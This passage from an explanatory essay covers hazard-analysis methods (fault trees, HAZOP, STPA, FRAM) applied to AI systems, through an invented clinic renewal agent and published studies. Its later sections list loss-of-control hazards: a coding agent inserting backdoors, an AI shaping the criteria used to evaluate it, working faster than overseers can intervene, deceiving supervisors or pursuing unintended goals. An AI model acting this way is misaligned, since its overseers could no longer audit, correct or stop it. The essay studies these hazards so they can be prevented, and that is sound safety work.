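so there are two. Now suppose that, for any given renewal, A has a probability of 0.02, R of 0.1, B of 0.02 and C of 0.01, and that the four are independent of each other. (The numbers are invented.)

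| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Chances in 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| A and R | 0.02 × 0.1 | 20 |
| A, B and C | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.01 | 0.04 |

Almost all of the risk comes from incomplete records, so asking patients what else they take could remove most of it, while a perfect checker would remove almost none. Fault trees are useful for finding differences like this, whose size few people would guess.

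The calculation goes badly wrong if the analyst overlooks that R appears twice. With these numbers, the agent misses 11.8% of conflicts and the checker misses 10.9%. Treating these misses as independent gives 0.02 × 0.118 × 0.109, or about 2.6 in 10,000, roughly an eighth of the true figure. Thomas gives an example of engineers making the same mistake with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose booster rockets had a primary and a backup seal at each joint. People believed that the two seals were independent, but low temperature and mechanical pressure affected both, and they failed together in 1986.

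The algebra of a fault tree guarantees that it gives every minimal combination of its bottom-level events that would cause the failure, but not that the tree includes every relevant event. Thomas describes a tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that covers the cases where no alert appears and where the air traffic controller takes the alert for a false alarm, but omits the case where the controller doesn't notice the alert. He argues that analysts have no way to verify that they have found all the causes, and no rule for when to stop. In practice they often stop where things get complicated, for example at a box labelled "software failure". Thomas helped develop a rival method, STPA, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the missing event is easy to see once he points it out.

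The clinic's tree has a similar gap. It partly covers the warfarin patient, because her record omits the ibuprofen. But she had told the agent about the ibuprofen, and the tree has no event for an agent that has the right information but no rule requiring it to use that information. The analyst could easily add such an event, but nothing in the method prompts this.

### HAZOP

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) gives the analyst more prompting. The British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed it for chemical plants in 1964, according to Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013). A team goes through the design and pairs each quantity, such as flow or temperature, with a set of guide words. For flow, these are "none", "more of", "less of", "reverse", "elsewhere" and "as well as". "Reverse",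 for example, prompts the team to ask what could send the liquid backwards through the pipe, and what would happen if the liquid flowed that way.

Engineers have adapted the method to software and to human tasks. The clinic's analysts could apply the guide words to each function of the agent, and add "instead of" and "late":

| Function | Guide word | Deviation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a renewal | More | The renewal is for a higher dose than the doctor prescribed | H-1 |
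| Send a renewal | Less | The agent renews three of the patient's four medicines | H-2 |
| Send a renewal | Instead of | The agent renews a drug with a similar name | H-1, H-2 |
| Reply to the patient | As well as | The agent answers the question and adds wrong advice about skipping a dose | H-4 |
| Reply to the patient | Elsewhere | The reply goes to an old address that a former partner still reads | H-5 |
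| Pass on an urgent report | Late | The report reaches a nurse after 40 minutes | H-3 |

These rows are more informative than "misreads a message" in the FMEA table, although most of them involve the same language model. To think of them, the team only needed to know what the model was supposed to do, not how it works.

HAZOP pairs each function with each guide word, so three functions and eight guide words give 24 pairings. A team can consider all 24 and still miss possible failures, because a pairing can have several meanings and the team may stop at the first one it thinks of. For example, "send a renewal" with "more" could mean too many tablets or the same renewal sent twice. People also chose the guide words, and Thomas reports that critics of the software versions of HAZOP object to how ad hoc that choice was.

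A deeper limit is that every row describes a deviation from what the designers intended, and the agent followed the designers' rule when it renewed the warfarin. A thoughtful team might begin to question the rule while discussing it, but the guide words only prompt them to look for departures from it.

### STPA

STPA starts from losses and hazards rather than from a failure or a deviation. After naming them, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Each controller has a process model, which is its beliefs about whatever it controls. For a human controller, this is usually called a mental model.

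In the clinic, a senior doctor sets the renewal rules. Nurses and doctors can approve or reject a renewal that the agent refers to them, and they can suspend the agent. The agent sends renewals and replies to patients. The agent gets feedback from patients' messages and records, and the staff get feedback from the messages the agent passes on.

Drawing the diagram can itself reveal a flaw, as Leveson and Thomas observe in the *STPA Handbook*. The nurses are supposed to suspend the agent if it starts making bad renewals. But they see only the cases it refers to them, not the renewals it sends on its own, so they lack the information they need to decide when to suspend it.

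The analyst then considers four ways each command could lead to a hazard. An entry must name the controller, the command and the circumstances that make it unsafe.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent does not send a renewal when the patient's prescription is about to run out | H-2 |
| Provided | The agent sends a renewal when it conflicts with another medicine and no clinician has approved it | H-1 |
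| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent sends the renewal two days after the old prescription ran out | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent keeps an automatic monthly renewal going after a change in the patient's condition has made the medicine dangerous | H-1 |

The bottom row applies only to commands that last for some time, so a one-off renewal would have no entry there. The second row covers the warfarin patient, regardless of whether something broke or the agent followed its rules, because the row is defined only by what the agent did and when that is dangerous.

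The last step is to ask why each unsafe action might occur, and how a hazard could arise even if the controller acts correctly. In their workshop slides, Thomas and colleagues divide the answers into four classes. For the case in which a patient's prescription is about to run out and she gets no renewal, the classes would be:

| Class | What happens | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controller behaviour | The agent has the correct end date but sends nothing | It takes a complaint about side effects as a request to stop |
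| Feedback | The agent has the wrong end date | A hospital changed the dose and didn't tell the clinic |
| Execution of the command | The agent sends the renewal but the prescription system never receives it | The connection fails |
| Controlled process | The system receives the renewal but issues no prescription | A new rule requires a doctor's signature for this drug |

Three yes-or-no questions generate all four classes. Did the agent send the renewal? If it didn't, did it have the right information? If it sent the renewal, did the prescription system receive it? Any case in which the patient still has no prescription falls into exactly one class. The slides offer prompts to help people fill in the last column, but label them "not a checklist", and several of the lists end with "Etc." The analysis is therefore exhaustive down to the four classes but open-ended below them, where engineers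 find the specific causes they have to fix.

The formal classes are fairly new. Thomas's goals in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2023) include letting analysts review scenarios for completeness and making the results depend less on who does the analysis. Under the older procedure, analysts worked backwards from each unsafe action and could easily get stuck or stop early. In *Developing STPA Scenarios* (2025), Thomas reports that the formal approach works and frequently finds previously unknown flaws, but has more steps and takes longer to teach.

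STPA can also produce very long lists. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. However, Thomas and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, report that engineers found seven critical flaws in 26 hours of work on a software design that was already approved and ready to ship. The people reporting this result teach and promote the method, and the result doesn't show how many flaws remained, but finding seven critical flaws was worth 26 hours of work.

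### Are the four types of unsafe action complete?

Leveson and Thomas claim in the *STPA Handbook* that the four types are "provably complete" and that no other category of unsafe control action exists. They don't give the proof there, but the core of one is that, at any moment, a controller either gives a command or doesn't. If giving it would lead to a hazard, the action belongs to the "provided" type, and if withholding it would, it belongs to the "not provided" type. Timing errors are in principle cases of these two types, because a controller that gives a command late has withheld it while it was necessary, and one that gives a command for too long is still giving it when it should have stopped. The handbook treats a command of the wrong size or direction, such as a wrong dose, as a subcategory of "provided".

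Thomas's thesis makes this precise. He defines a hazardous control action as a combination of four things:

(SC, T, CA, Co)

where SC is the controller, T is the type, CA is the control action and Co is the context. T has only two values, "provided" and "not provided". The context consists of variables, each with a set of possible values. If there are k variables, and the first has n₁ values, the second n₂ and so on, then each command has

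N = 2 × n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

candidates, and a computer can list them all. Engineers then go through the list and delete the harmless ones.

For example, the command to renew a medicine that the patient needs could have three yes-or-no variables: whether the current prescription runs out today, whether the renewal conflicts with another medicine, and whether a clinician has approved it. These give eight contexts and 16 candidates.

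| Prescription | Conflict? | Approved? | Hazard if the agent sends the renewal | Hazard if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs out today | Yes | No | H-1 | H-2 |
| Runs out today | Yes | Yes | None | H-2 |
| Runs out today | No | Yes or no | None | H-2 |
| Has weeks to run | Yes | No | H-1 | None |
| Has weeks to run | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Has weeks to run | No | Yes or no | None | None |

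Six of the 16 candidates are hazardous. In the top row, the agent causes a hazard whatever it does. No rule about when to send renewals can prevent this, so the clinic has to change the design, for example by having the agent refer conflicts to a doctor a week before the prescription ends. Thomas shows that software can flag such cases by searching for any context in which both giving and withholding a command are hazardous.

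Thomas also analysed a much more serious system, the command to close a valve on the main steam line of a nuclear plant. Closing the valve isolates a leaking part of the cooling system but also removes a way of cooling the reactor. His four variables gave 16 contexts. In seven of them, all with a leak or rupture and inadequate backup cooling, both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, he concluded that earlier safety analyses may not have examined these seven cases for this valve. This is good evidence that going through every combination finds cases that experts overlook.

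Thomas describes the generated list as a superset of the real hazardous actions, so engineers only need to remove entries. But he also writes that the method is "not infallible", because it relies on the analyst to choose the right variables and values. For example, a hospital may have already renewed the patient's medicine under another brand name. If the agent renews it too, she may take both and get a double dose. None of the three variables above records the hospital's renewal. Adding a fourth that does would double the list from 16 candidates to 32, but nothing in the shorter list shows that candidates are missing. Engineers can also mistakenly delete a hazardous candidate because it looks harmless.

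The method's history shows that the logical proof guarantees little in practice. According to a footnote in the thesis, early versions of STPA didn't include "applied too long". The method's developers added it in 2011, after the systematic procedure turned up hazardous actions they had missed. In principle, "provided" already covered those actions, but people think of more examples when they have a specific prompt. Thomas keeps "too early" and "too late" as separate columns for the same reason, even though his mathematics doesn't need them.

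The claim of completeness is true, but it means only that any unsafe command will fit one of the four types. Sorting animals into cats and non-cats also covers every animal, but it doesn't help someone list all the animals in a forest. An analyst using the four types can still fail to think of an unsafe command, and the diagram may not include that command.

### FRAM and drift in ordinary practice

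None of these techniques is especially good at finding gradual change, such as nurses who slowly stop reading what they approve. Functional resonance analysis (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel proposed in 2004, is better suited to this because it starts from how ordinary work varies. As Thomas describes it, the analyst identifies the essential functions of a system and describes each by six attributes: inputs, outputs, resources, controls, preconditions and timing. The analyst then uses a checklist to work out how much each function could vary, looks for ways the variations could combine, and proposes barriers and things to monitor.

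For the function "a nurse reviews a renewal", the input is the agent's summary, the output is an approval or rejection, and an important resource is the nurse's time. A review takes a minute and a half on a quiet day but ten seconds on the Monday after a holiday, when the agent's summaries are longer because patients have written more, and the pharmacy wants its orders by noon. Each of these things is normal, but together they mean that nobody really reads the renewals that morning. If that causes no visible harm, ten seconds may become the usual time. An analyst who compares the diagram with actual practice every few months could notice the change.

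FRAM covers the functions that the analyst identified, the links between them and the variations on the checklist. Thomas objects that it is limited to accidents that arise from normal variation, so it misses those in which nothing varies, as when a program does the same wrong thing every time. It would probably miss the clinic's bad rule about warfarin. He also noted in 2013 that people had applied it to only a few systems. Both points are reasons to use FRAM alongside another method.

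### Do component-failure methods suit machine learning?

Khlaaf argues that AI researchers have borrowed techniques such as FMEA and fault trees without noticing that they assume failures are random. Hardware does fail at random, as when a relay wears out or radiation damages a chip, and engineers can measure how often this happens across thousands of similar parts. Software failures, however, are systematic. If two threads of a program change the same variable at the wrong moment, the program will fail whenever those conditions recur, and the only remedy is to change the design. Khlaaf thinks that treating such failures as random is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the design problems that cause them. She thinks the problem is worse for machine-learning models because of their scale, their unpredictable outputs and the lack of good methods for verifying what they have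 learned.

Someone might reply that evaluators can measure a model's error rate as easily as a relay's. If tests show that the agent overlooks 2% of conflicts, it seems the clinic could put 0.02 into its fault tree, as in the example above.

Problems arise when the clinic uses the 2% miss rate as engineers use a relay's failure rate. It might run a second copy of the agent as a check and expect both to miss a conflict only 0.02 × 0.02 of the time, or 4 in 10,000. But if the agent's mistakes all involve foreign brand names, the second copy will make the same mistakes and the rate will stay at 2%. The rate could also jump if the clinic opened a branch where many patients buy their medicines abroad, even if the agent hadn't changed, because the 2% describes the agent together with a particular set of messages. It is a good probability as long as the messages stay similar and nobody assumes that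 mistakes are independent, but those conditions are hard to meet for a system that anyone can write to.

This is a strong objection to the arithmetic but a weaker one to the techniques as a whole. AND and OR gates work equally well for systematic and random failures, and the tree for H-1 correctly showed that incomplete records were the main problem. The clinic also has many ordinary parts, such as alarms and network connections, for which FMEA is the right tool. Khlaaf describes FMEA as a method for component-level defects that belongs inside a wider framework covering the whole system's behaviour, and she names STPA among the additional techniques that engineers need for complex interactions. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of road-vehicle electronics, takes a similar view of the older methods. Raeisdanaei and colleagues quote a passage in which it describes FMEA and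 HAZOP as suitable "to support hazard identification".

Khlaaf is therefore mainly criticizing developers who apply FMEA to a model and consider the analysis complete, and she is right to do so. In the clinic's FMEA table, the row for the language model mattered most but was nearly empty.

### Checking the model itself

Every technique starts from a drawing or list that the analyst supplies. STPA has some checks on these inputs. An unsafe control action that fits no listed hazard can reveal that a hazard is missing, as the needless return to an earlier version did in the Google example. Leveson and Thomas also suggest checking that every physical process has a controller, and that every controller gets the information it needs for its responsibilities. Even an analyst who mistakes a command for feedback will usually find the same problems a step later, when looking at missing or delayed feedback.

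These checks find places where two parts of the analysis disagree, so they can't find something missing from every part. For example, suppose that many of the clinic's elderly patients share their accounts with their children. A daughter who manages her mother's prescriptions asks the agent about her own headaches, and the agent advises her based on her mother's record. Each technique could include this hazard once somebody thought of it. But the parts list, the tree, the table of functions and the control structure are all based on the assumption that a message from an account comes from the patient, so the checks find no disagreement between them.

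Some hazards are left out because of the kind of model used. A control structure represents commands and information, and Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it typically doesn't capture physical facts such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. If the clinic keeps its records server and the backup in the same basement, a flood could destroy both, but the diagram would look the same as if they were in different cities.

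Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, say that in every comparison so far it found all the causes that the older methods found and many more. Even if this is right, such a comparison can only count causes that at least one of the techniques found. Analysts who share a picture of the system will tend to miss the same causes, whichever technique they use.

Automation has the same limit. Raeisdanaei and colleagues have people supply the losses, hazards and control structure, then use a language model to generate unsafe control actions and scenarios, which a human engineer reviews. They cite two earlier evaluations in which about half or less of such output was correct, but those used models that are now very old, and the quality will keep improving. Even a perfect generator would fill in only the cells for the diagram it received. A language model could also suggest additions to the diagram,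 but nobody would know when the suggestions were complete.

A general-purpose AI system also has no fixed list of functions for a HAZOP team to work through. A patient may ask the clinic's agent to interpret a photograph of a rash, or to draft a letter to an employer about sick leave, and it will probably try. The system's structure can be just as hard to define. Barrett and colleagues limited their STPA study to a simple control system, and say the study doesn't yet fully address systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves, or systems with no single controller.

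The analysts would have to compare their model with what actually happens in the clinic. The receptionist could quickly have told them about the shared accounts, but none of the techniques required them to ask her.

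## What has hazard analysis found when applied to AI systems?

Researchers have applied hazard analysis to AI systems since at least 2021. Their most distinctive findings concern the people and procedures around a model, and include decisions that nobody is clearly responsible for and checks that come too late to help. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal these problems. However, most of the studies are demonstrations on simplified systems, so the hazards they list are usually possibilities that someone still has to check.

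### Codex, a model that writes code

OpenAI carried out one of the first analyses, on Codex, a language model that it had trained further on publicly available code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an early account of the work, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller one.

The hazard analysis of Codex began with tests of what the model could do. Engineers normally know this roughly when they start a hazard analysis, but nobody yet knew it about Codex. In these tests, Codex could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It also failed to write correct code for programs whose parts run at the same time, and it did best when the whole problem fitted into one function or module.

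They then named four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and "consequential error", in which false information leads people into mistakes that damage their lives. These are looser than the losses in STPA, because each definition includes a cause (information from the model). The analysts looked for hazards in six areas, including the model's applications, its alignment with users' intentions, the law, and economic and environmental effects. They gave each hazard a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Three of their examples were:

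| Hazard | Rating | What the rating meant |
|---|---|---|
| Codex helps a hostile group build a weapon or aerospace system | 1E | Acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code with built-in bias, such as a program that assumes everyone is male or female | 2B | Unacceptable until fixed |
| Codex adds new bugs to code that already has some | 2B | Unacceptable until fixed |

With safeguards, the two 2B hazards improved to 2C, which meant that senior managers had to decide whether to accept them.

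The weapons hazard got an E for probability because Codex could only manage narrow, tightly specified tasks. At D the same hazard would have been "undesirable", and at C it would have been unacceptable, reversing the decision. The reason for the E has since disappeared. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe coding agents inside AI companies that work on their own for hours or a whole day. Four years after the analysis, the hazard was still worth listing, but its probability rating was of little use. Khlaaf and colleagues had warned that the risk could grow as the model advanced, and had called for continuous evaluation of its capabilities.

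The analysts also listed several hazards that no test of Codex's code would have shown. Programmers might trust the model so much that they stop noticing errors, which the analysts called "falling asleep at the wheel". Companies might not know who is liable when the model reproduces code under a restrictive licence. Some programmers might lose their jobs. The analysts could find these hazards because they had to consider each of six areas, including the law and the economy.

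### Image generators

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) makes the case for using FMEA and STPA on machine learning, on the grounds that a model's effects depend on its surroundings and on society as well as on the model. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried both methods on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. To learn how people build and use these models, they ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate them. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software in a product, and an artist's use of the product. The results for the first two were:

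| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |

Twelve of the 22 failure modes in the training data had clear social or ethical consequences, although neither method was designed to look for these. One, which was new as far as Rismani and colleagues knew, involves language filters. Developers often filter out text that isn't in English, and the filter may also remove new English words or words that only certain social groups use. The model would then work less well for artists from those groups. An evaluator testing the model might notice that it handled some slang badly, but would have trouble tracing this to the filter.

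Both methods found the filter problem, but only STPA led the analysts to consider how the teams worked together. One unsafe control action was the ethics team giving its filtering requirements to the product team too late to be used. The FMEA listed filtering steps, so it had no natural place for a late message between two teams.

The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They didn't claim that the analyses were comprehensive. For the training data, for instance, they examined only four of the six control actions in their diagram. They also had no evidence that the language filter had hurt anyone, although a developer could check this fairly easily by running a list of recent slang through the filter and counting how many terms remain.

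### Loss of control

Later studies examined more capable systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a coding agent that might leak a company's secrets by inserting backdoors into its software. Mylius concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of existing capability thresholds and evaluations.

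Barrett and colleagues wanted a table of causes that engineers could reuse for many systems. They started with a simple arrangement in which people supervise a system containing an AI, and examined its parts one at a time: the supervisors' rules for acting, their beliefs about the system, the system itself, and the channels that carry commands and information. They came up with 16 example scenarios, which they didn't consider exhaustive. In one, the supervisors know they should switch the system off but depend on it too much to do so. In another, they relax the safety rules because there hasn't been an accident, though they may only have been lucky. Even when the AI refuses a command, it may not be at fault, because it may have correctly worked out that obeying would break one of the supervisors' own safety rules.

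Many of these scenarios, including deception and goals that differ from the ones the designers intended, were already familiar in AI safety. Barrett and colleagues assigned each one a place in the control loop, so that an engineer can work through the loop and check whether each one applies. But the hazard in every row of their table is the same: "System safety constraint X not met". The engineer has to supply X, so the table can help identify overlooked causes of a known hazard, but not hazards the engineer has missed.

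In Barrett and colleagues' worked example, an imaginary intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and report bomb plots. They list one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, an unidentified bomb threat. They treat false alarms only as something to keep within limits. If the agent misread a joke and police arrested an innocent person, this would not count as a loss, and repeating the analysis wouldn't reveal the omission.

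The study covered only the period when a system is in use, which leaves out its design and training. Besides the systems with several agents, with no single controller or with the ability to modify themselves, Barrett and colleagues also left out:

- systems in which an AI is the controller, or helps a human controller
- the managers and regulators above the people in control
- effects that pass between separate systems, including collusion between AI agents
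- malicious people inside or outside the system

They acknowledge that they know of no hazard analysis technique that can guarantee finding every hazard. The exclusions are sensible for a first study, but they leave out much of what happens at a large AI company, where AI systems monitor AI agents and managers decide how much of the agents' work a human will read.

### An AI company and its coding agent

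Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write and change the company's own code. They assumed that the company had reasonable safeguards, such as monitoring, human review and restricted access. They built the model from public sources, mainly safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

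They named six losses:

- intellectual property or confidential information
- integrity in following the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- legal standing or compliance with regulations
- human control over the company's infrastructure or code

None of the listed losses is a death. Carlucci and colleagues wrote the list from the company's point of view and treated society as a separate stakeholder with its own losses, because mixing the two would have blurred the system's boundary. This makes the analysis easier to manage, but a developer that stopped there would account only for its own losses.

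The eight hazards are more generally useful:

1. The AI has more permissions than its task requires.
2. The company puts the AI's work into use without an effective independent check.
3. Only automated tools filter important monitoring data before it reaches a person.
4. The safeguards don't match the model's real capabilities or autonomy.
5. The AI is working on a problem beyond what the company has validated it for.
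6. The AI works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.
7. The AI influences the criteria, tools or data that the company uses to evaluate it.
8. The company depends on the AI in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

A developer could test the model's capabilities thoroughly and still be in any of these states. The fourth could even follow from good test results, if a new model proved much more capable and nobody updated the safeguards.

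#### Who is in charge?

The first of their three methods was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which engineers apply to a written description of how a system will operate before they have a detailed design. For each command, the analyst asks which person or program gives it, what it acts on, and how that person or program learns the result. Carlucci and colleagues recorded 21 of these control relationships, involving 15 human, AI and other automated controllers. They found about 50 places where the published descriptions were incomplete or inconsistent, which fell into three main patterns.

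Four of the 21 actions had no named owner: deciding what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting the model if confidence in it falls, and reporting incidents to the regulator. Californian law requires risk assessments and incident reports, so it is odd that nobody was assigned to them.

The second pattern was that the documents describe tools that control access, block commands, test code and isolate the agent, but not who writes the rules these tools enforce. Each exception to a rule might be reasonable, but together the exceptions could make the rules much weaker, and reviewers who look at individual code changes might never notice.

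Carlucci and colleagues also found that a senior safety officer can expand a model's use, by letting staff use it before a full audit, but that no role can reduce its use. Their table partly contradicts this, because it gives that officer the authority to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The gap seems to be only that the documents don't name anyone who can pull back a model already in use.

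All of these are gaps in what companies have published. A company may have an excellent person in charge of incident reports without saying so publicly. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that these omissions still matter because outsiders can't check what a company doesn't disclose.

#### Late commands and gradual decline

The STPA reduced the company to three controllers (the safety team, a software engineer and the AI agent) and seven commands, and identified 22 unsafe control actions. In one, the safety team shuts down an agent only after it has produced something harmful. This can happen even if the team recognises the danger and the shutdown command works, because the approval procedure may be too slow.

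The second hazard is about work that enters use without a proper check, but the seven commands don't include approving code, and the table has no entry for a reviewer who approves bad code. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept the diagram simple and treated mechanisms like review as parts of larger control loops.

Code review is central to the third method, FRAM, which looks for trouble in the ordinary variation of work. Here Carlucci and colleagues found four ways in which good safeguards could decline without anything breaking:

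- The same pressures, such as the wish to work faster, gradually weaken several safeguards at once.
- The company switches to a new model overnight, while its monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- The AI writes more and more of the code and tests, so its own habits become the standard for judging its later work.
- Reviewers read the AI's explanation of a change before or alongside the change itself, so they tend to confirm the explanation when they should be judging the code independently.

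They also reported discarding two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the company's safeguards and the other because it was ordinary software quality control. This makes the remaining four somewhat more credible.

FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how people are supposed to work. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it isn't suited to an AI that deliberately works against its overseers. Carlucci and colleagues say they haven't confirmed that any of the hazards or patterns occurs in practice. They also say that other analysts might have produced a different set.

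### Does a taxonomy give systematic coverage?

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from a taxonomy of the AI system's "aspects", whereas the studies described so far started from a diagram or a list of steps. These aspects include the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, and its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do). They claim that this provides "systematic hazard coverage", unlike methods that assess only the hazards people mention most often.

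Assessors use the aspects, together with the areas of life that the system could affect, as prompts for finding hazards. They then trace causal pathways from an aspect of the system to harm in society. For the clinic's messaging agent, one pathway might begin with its knowledge of medicines and its power to renew prescriptions. A patient could learn which symptoms to describe to get more sleeping pills and tell friends, until the clinic is supplying many students at a school. Assessors can also work backward, for example from teenagers misusing sleeping pills to the knowledge and powers the agent would need for that to happen.

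For each risk, the assessor estimates severity and likelihood in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and writes down the evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. Broad bands are sensible when there is little history to learn from, and other people can dispute specific assumptions because they are written down.

The claim of systematic coverage is harder to defend. Wisakanto and colleagues also describe their approach as "sampling of adjacent hazards", and a sample leaves some hazards out. As an invented example, a taxonomy with 20 capabilities, 20 subjects, 10 affordances and 10 areas of impact would give 40,000 combinations of one from each. Assessing them all at ten minutes each would take one person more than three years of full-time work, so in practice an assessor would look at perhaps a few hundred. Those few hundred could include every capability,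 subject, affordance and area of impact and still miss the dangerous combination.

Coverage is therefore systematic in that an assessor considers every heading. This is better than assessing whichever risks are in the news, but it doesn't make the assessment complete. The report card has the same limit, because it aggregates only the risks that somebody assessed. Wisakanto and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They accept that no current method can provide complete guarantees of safety, and they recommend leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen risks. A taxonomy doesn't determine how large that buffer should be, which is the difficult part.

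### Can language models do the analysis?

If the number of combinations is the problem, a language model is an obvious solution, since it doesn't get bored. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT with published STPA results by human experts for two systems, a car's automatic emergency brake and a program that manages electricity demand. They tried three ways of working:

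| Way of working | Unsafe control actions found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT does the whole analysis from one request | Some new ones, but not all of the experts' |
| Experts prompt ChatGPT at each step without examining its answers | All of the experts', plus more |
| Experts examine each answer and use it to write the next prompt | All of the experts', plus the most new ones |

This is encouraging, but the most successful approach also took the most expert time. The published analyses might also have grown with several more hours of review. Both were already public, so they may have been in ChatGPT's training data.

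Qi and colleagues then tested how prompt wording affected the results, using 38 commands from the electricity system. A prompt written specifically for STPA raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with a plain question. But it yielded on average 1.5 fewer correctly identified unsafe actions per command than a general-purpose prompt. The general-purpose prompt is probably better for anyone worried about omissions, since the extra mistakes can be deleted by hand.

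Language models have become much better since 2023, and researchers now routinely use them for hazard analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had one model generate about 250 scenarios from their 22 unsafe control actions, and another group the scenarios into 35 general types. They warn that using models this way can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that keeps a language model from skipping possible unsafe actions during a hazard analysis. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. The model can still leave a controller out of the control structure.

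Models from five companies analyzed the same three conventional systems (an emergency brake, a drug pump and a drone's landing system). With identical instructions, the least thorough model found an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and the most thorough found 183. No human experts checked these lists, so nobody knows how many of the 183 were useful. But a company that used only the least thorough model could not have told from its output that another model would find four times as many.

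Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself, which can cause harm if, for example, it invents a safety standard or loses track of which model wrote what. They derived eight principles for governing such tools, including logging every request to the model and blocking the release of any report that contains errors. They then had language models analyse a description of the tool to see whether they would find the same eight principles. Two strong models found all eight between them, while two weaker ones found three. The strong pair also found all eight for a different tool that reviews code.

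This is good evidence that more capable models make better analysts, but the measurement has problems. A program searched for key phrases to determine whether a model had found a principle, and its results agreed only moderately with a language model's judgments. With the weaker pair, a longer description of the same tool raised the score from three principles to eight. An early experiment had suggested that the models also found more principles when their instructions included a fuller set of rules. When Tetteh and colleagues repeated it under more controlled conditions, the models found six of the eight principles with no rules and three with the full set. The researchers reported this result and dropped the claim.

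A score of eight out of eight also can't show whether the researchers missed a ninth principle. Tetteh and colleagues accept that a more capable model might find one. Measuring completeness would require a list of hazards from another source, such as accidents after the analysis.

### Were the findings new, and were they right?

Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of a model's capabilities or tendencies would have revealed none of their findings. This is clearly true of the gaps in authority, because questioning a model can't show who is allowed to switch it off. It is also true of the late filtering requirements in the image study and the legal problems in the Codex study.

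Evaluators can test some of the other findings if they test more than the model. To find out whether the AI's explanations mislead reviewers, a company could plant errors in 100 code changes, show half of the reviewers the explanations, and compare how many errors each group catches. To find out whether a shutdown would come too late, it could hold an unannounced drill. Hazard analysis is useful here because evaluators can use it to choose which experiments to run.

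It's less clear that these discoveries required a formal method. An experienced auditor who asked "who can stop this?" might have found the gap in authority in an afternoon. A fair comparison would give two groups the same documents and the same number of hours, have only one group use STPA or FRAM, and ask independent experts to judge the results without knowing which group produced them. Comparing a structured analysis with the usual hurried discussion can't separate the effect of the method from that of spending more time.

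It is even harder to tell whether the lists were right, because none of the papers can show how its list fared after publication. The Codex analysis has the best support. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a separate study from about the same time that also found the model suggesting insecure code, and the growth of coding agents has shown that they were right to keep watching the model's capabilities. But the study was evidence of a hazard that already existed, and neither it nor the growth of coding agents shows that the analysts could predict an accident.

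The Hugging Face breach allows a rough check of Carlucci and colleagues' list of hazards at an AI company, although they had modelled everyday coding work. Their fourth hazard, safeguards that don't match the model's capabilities, fits the incident well. But it would fit almost any incident in which a model did something its developer had tried to prevent, so the match is weak evidence. Their six losses fit badly because the breach harmed another company, and on their list that harm would count only if it damaged the developer's own interests, such as its reputation or legal standing.

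## How do current AI frameworks choose their risk dimensions?

AI developers and regulators rarely use hazard analysis to write their lists of risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review published by an Oxford research group, describes the use of such methods on the most advanced AI systems as "comparatively limited". Some companies set written rules for what to include, and others rely on their experts' judgement about which disasters are most likely. Committees negotiate some lists, and regulators write others. Each method tends to leave out different risks.

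### Selection criteria

OpenAI has the most explicit method. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework by Meta.

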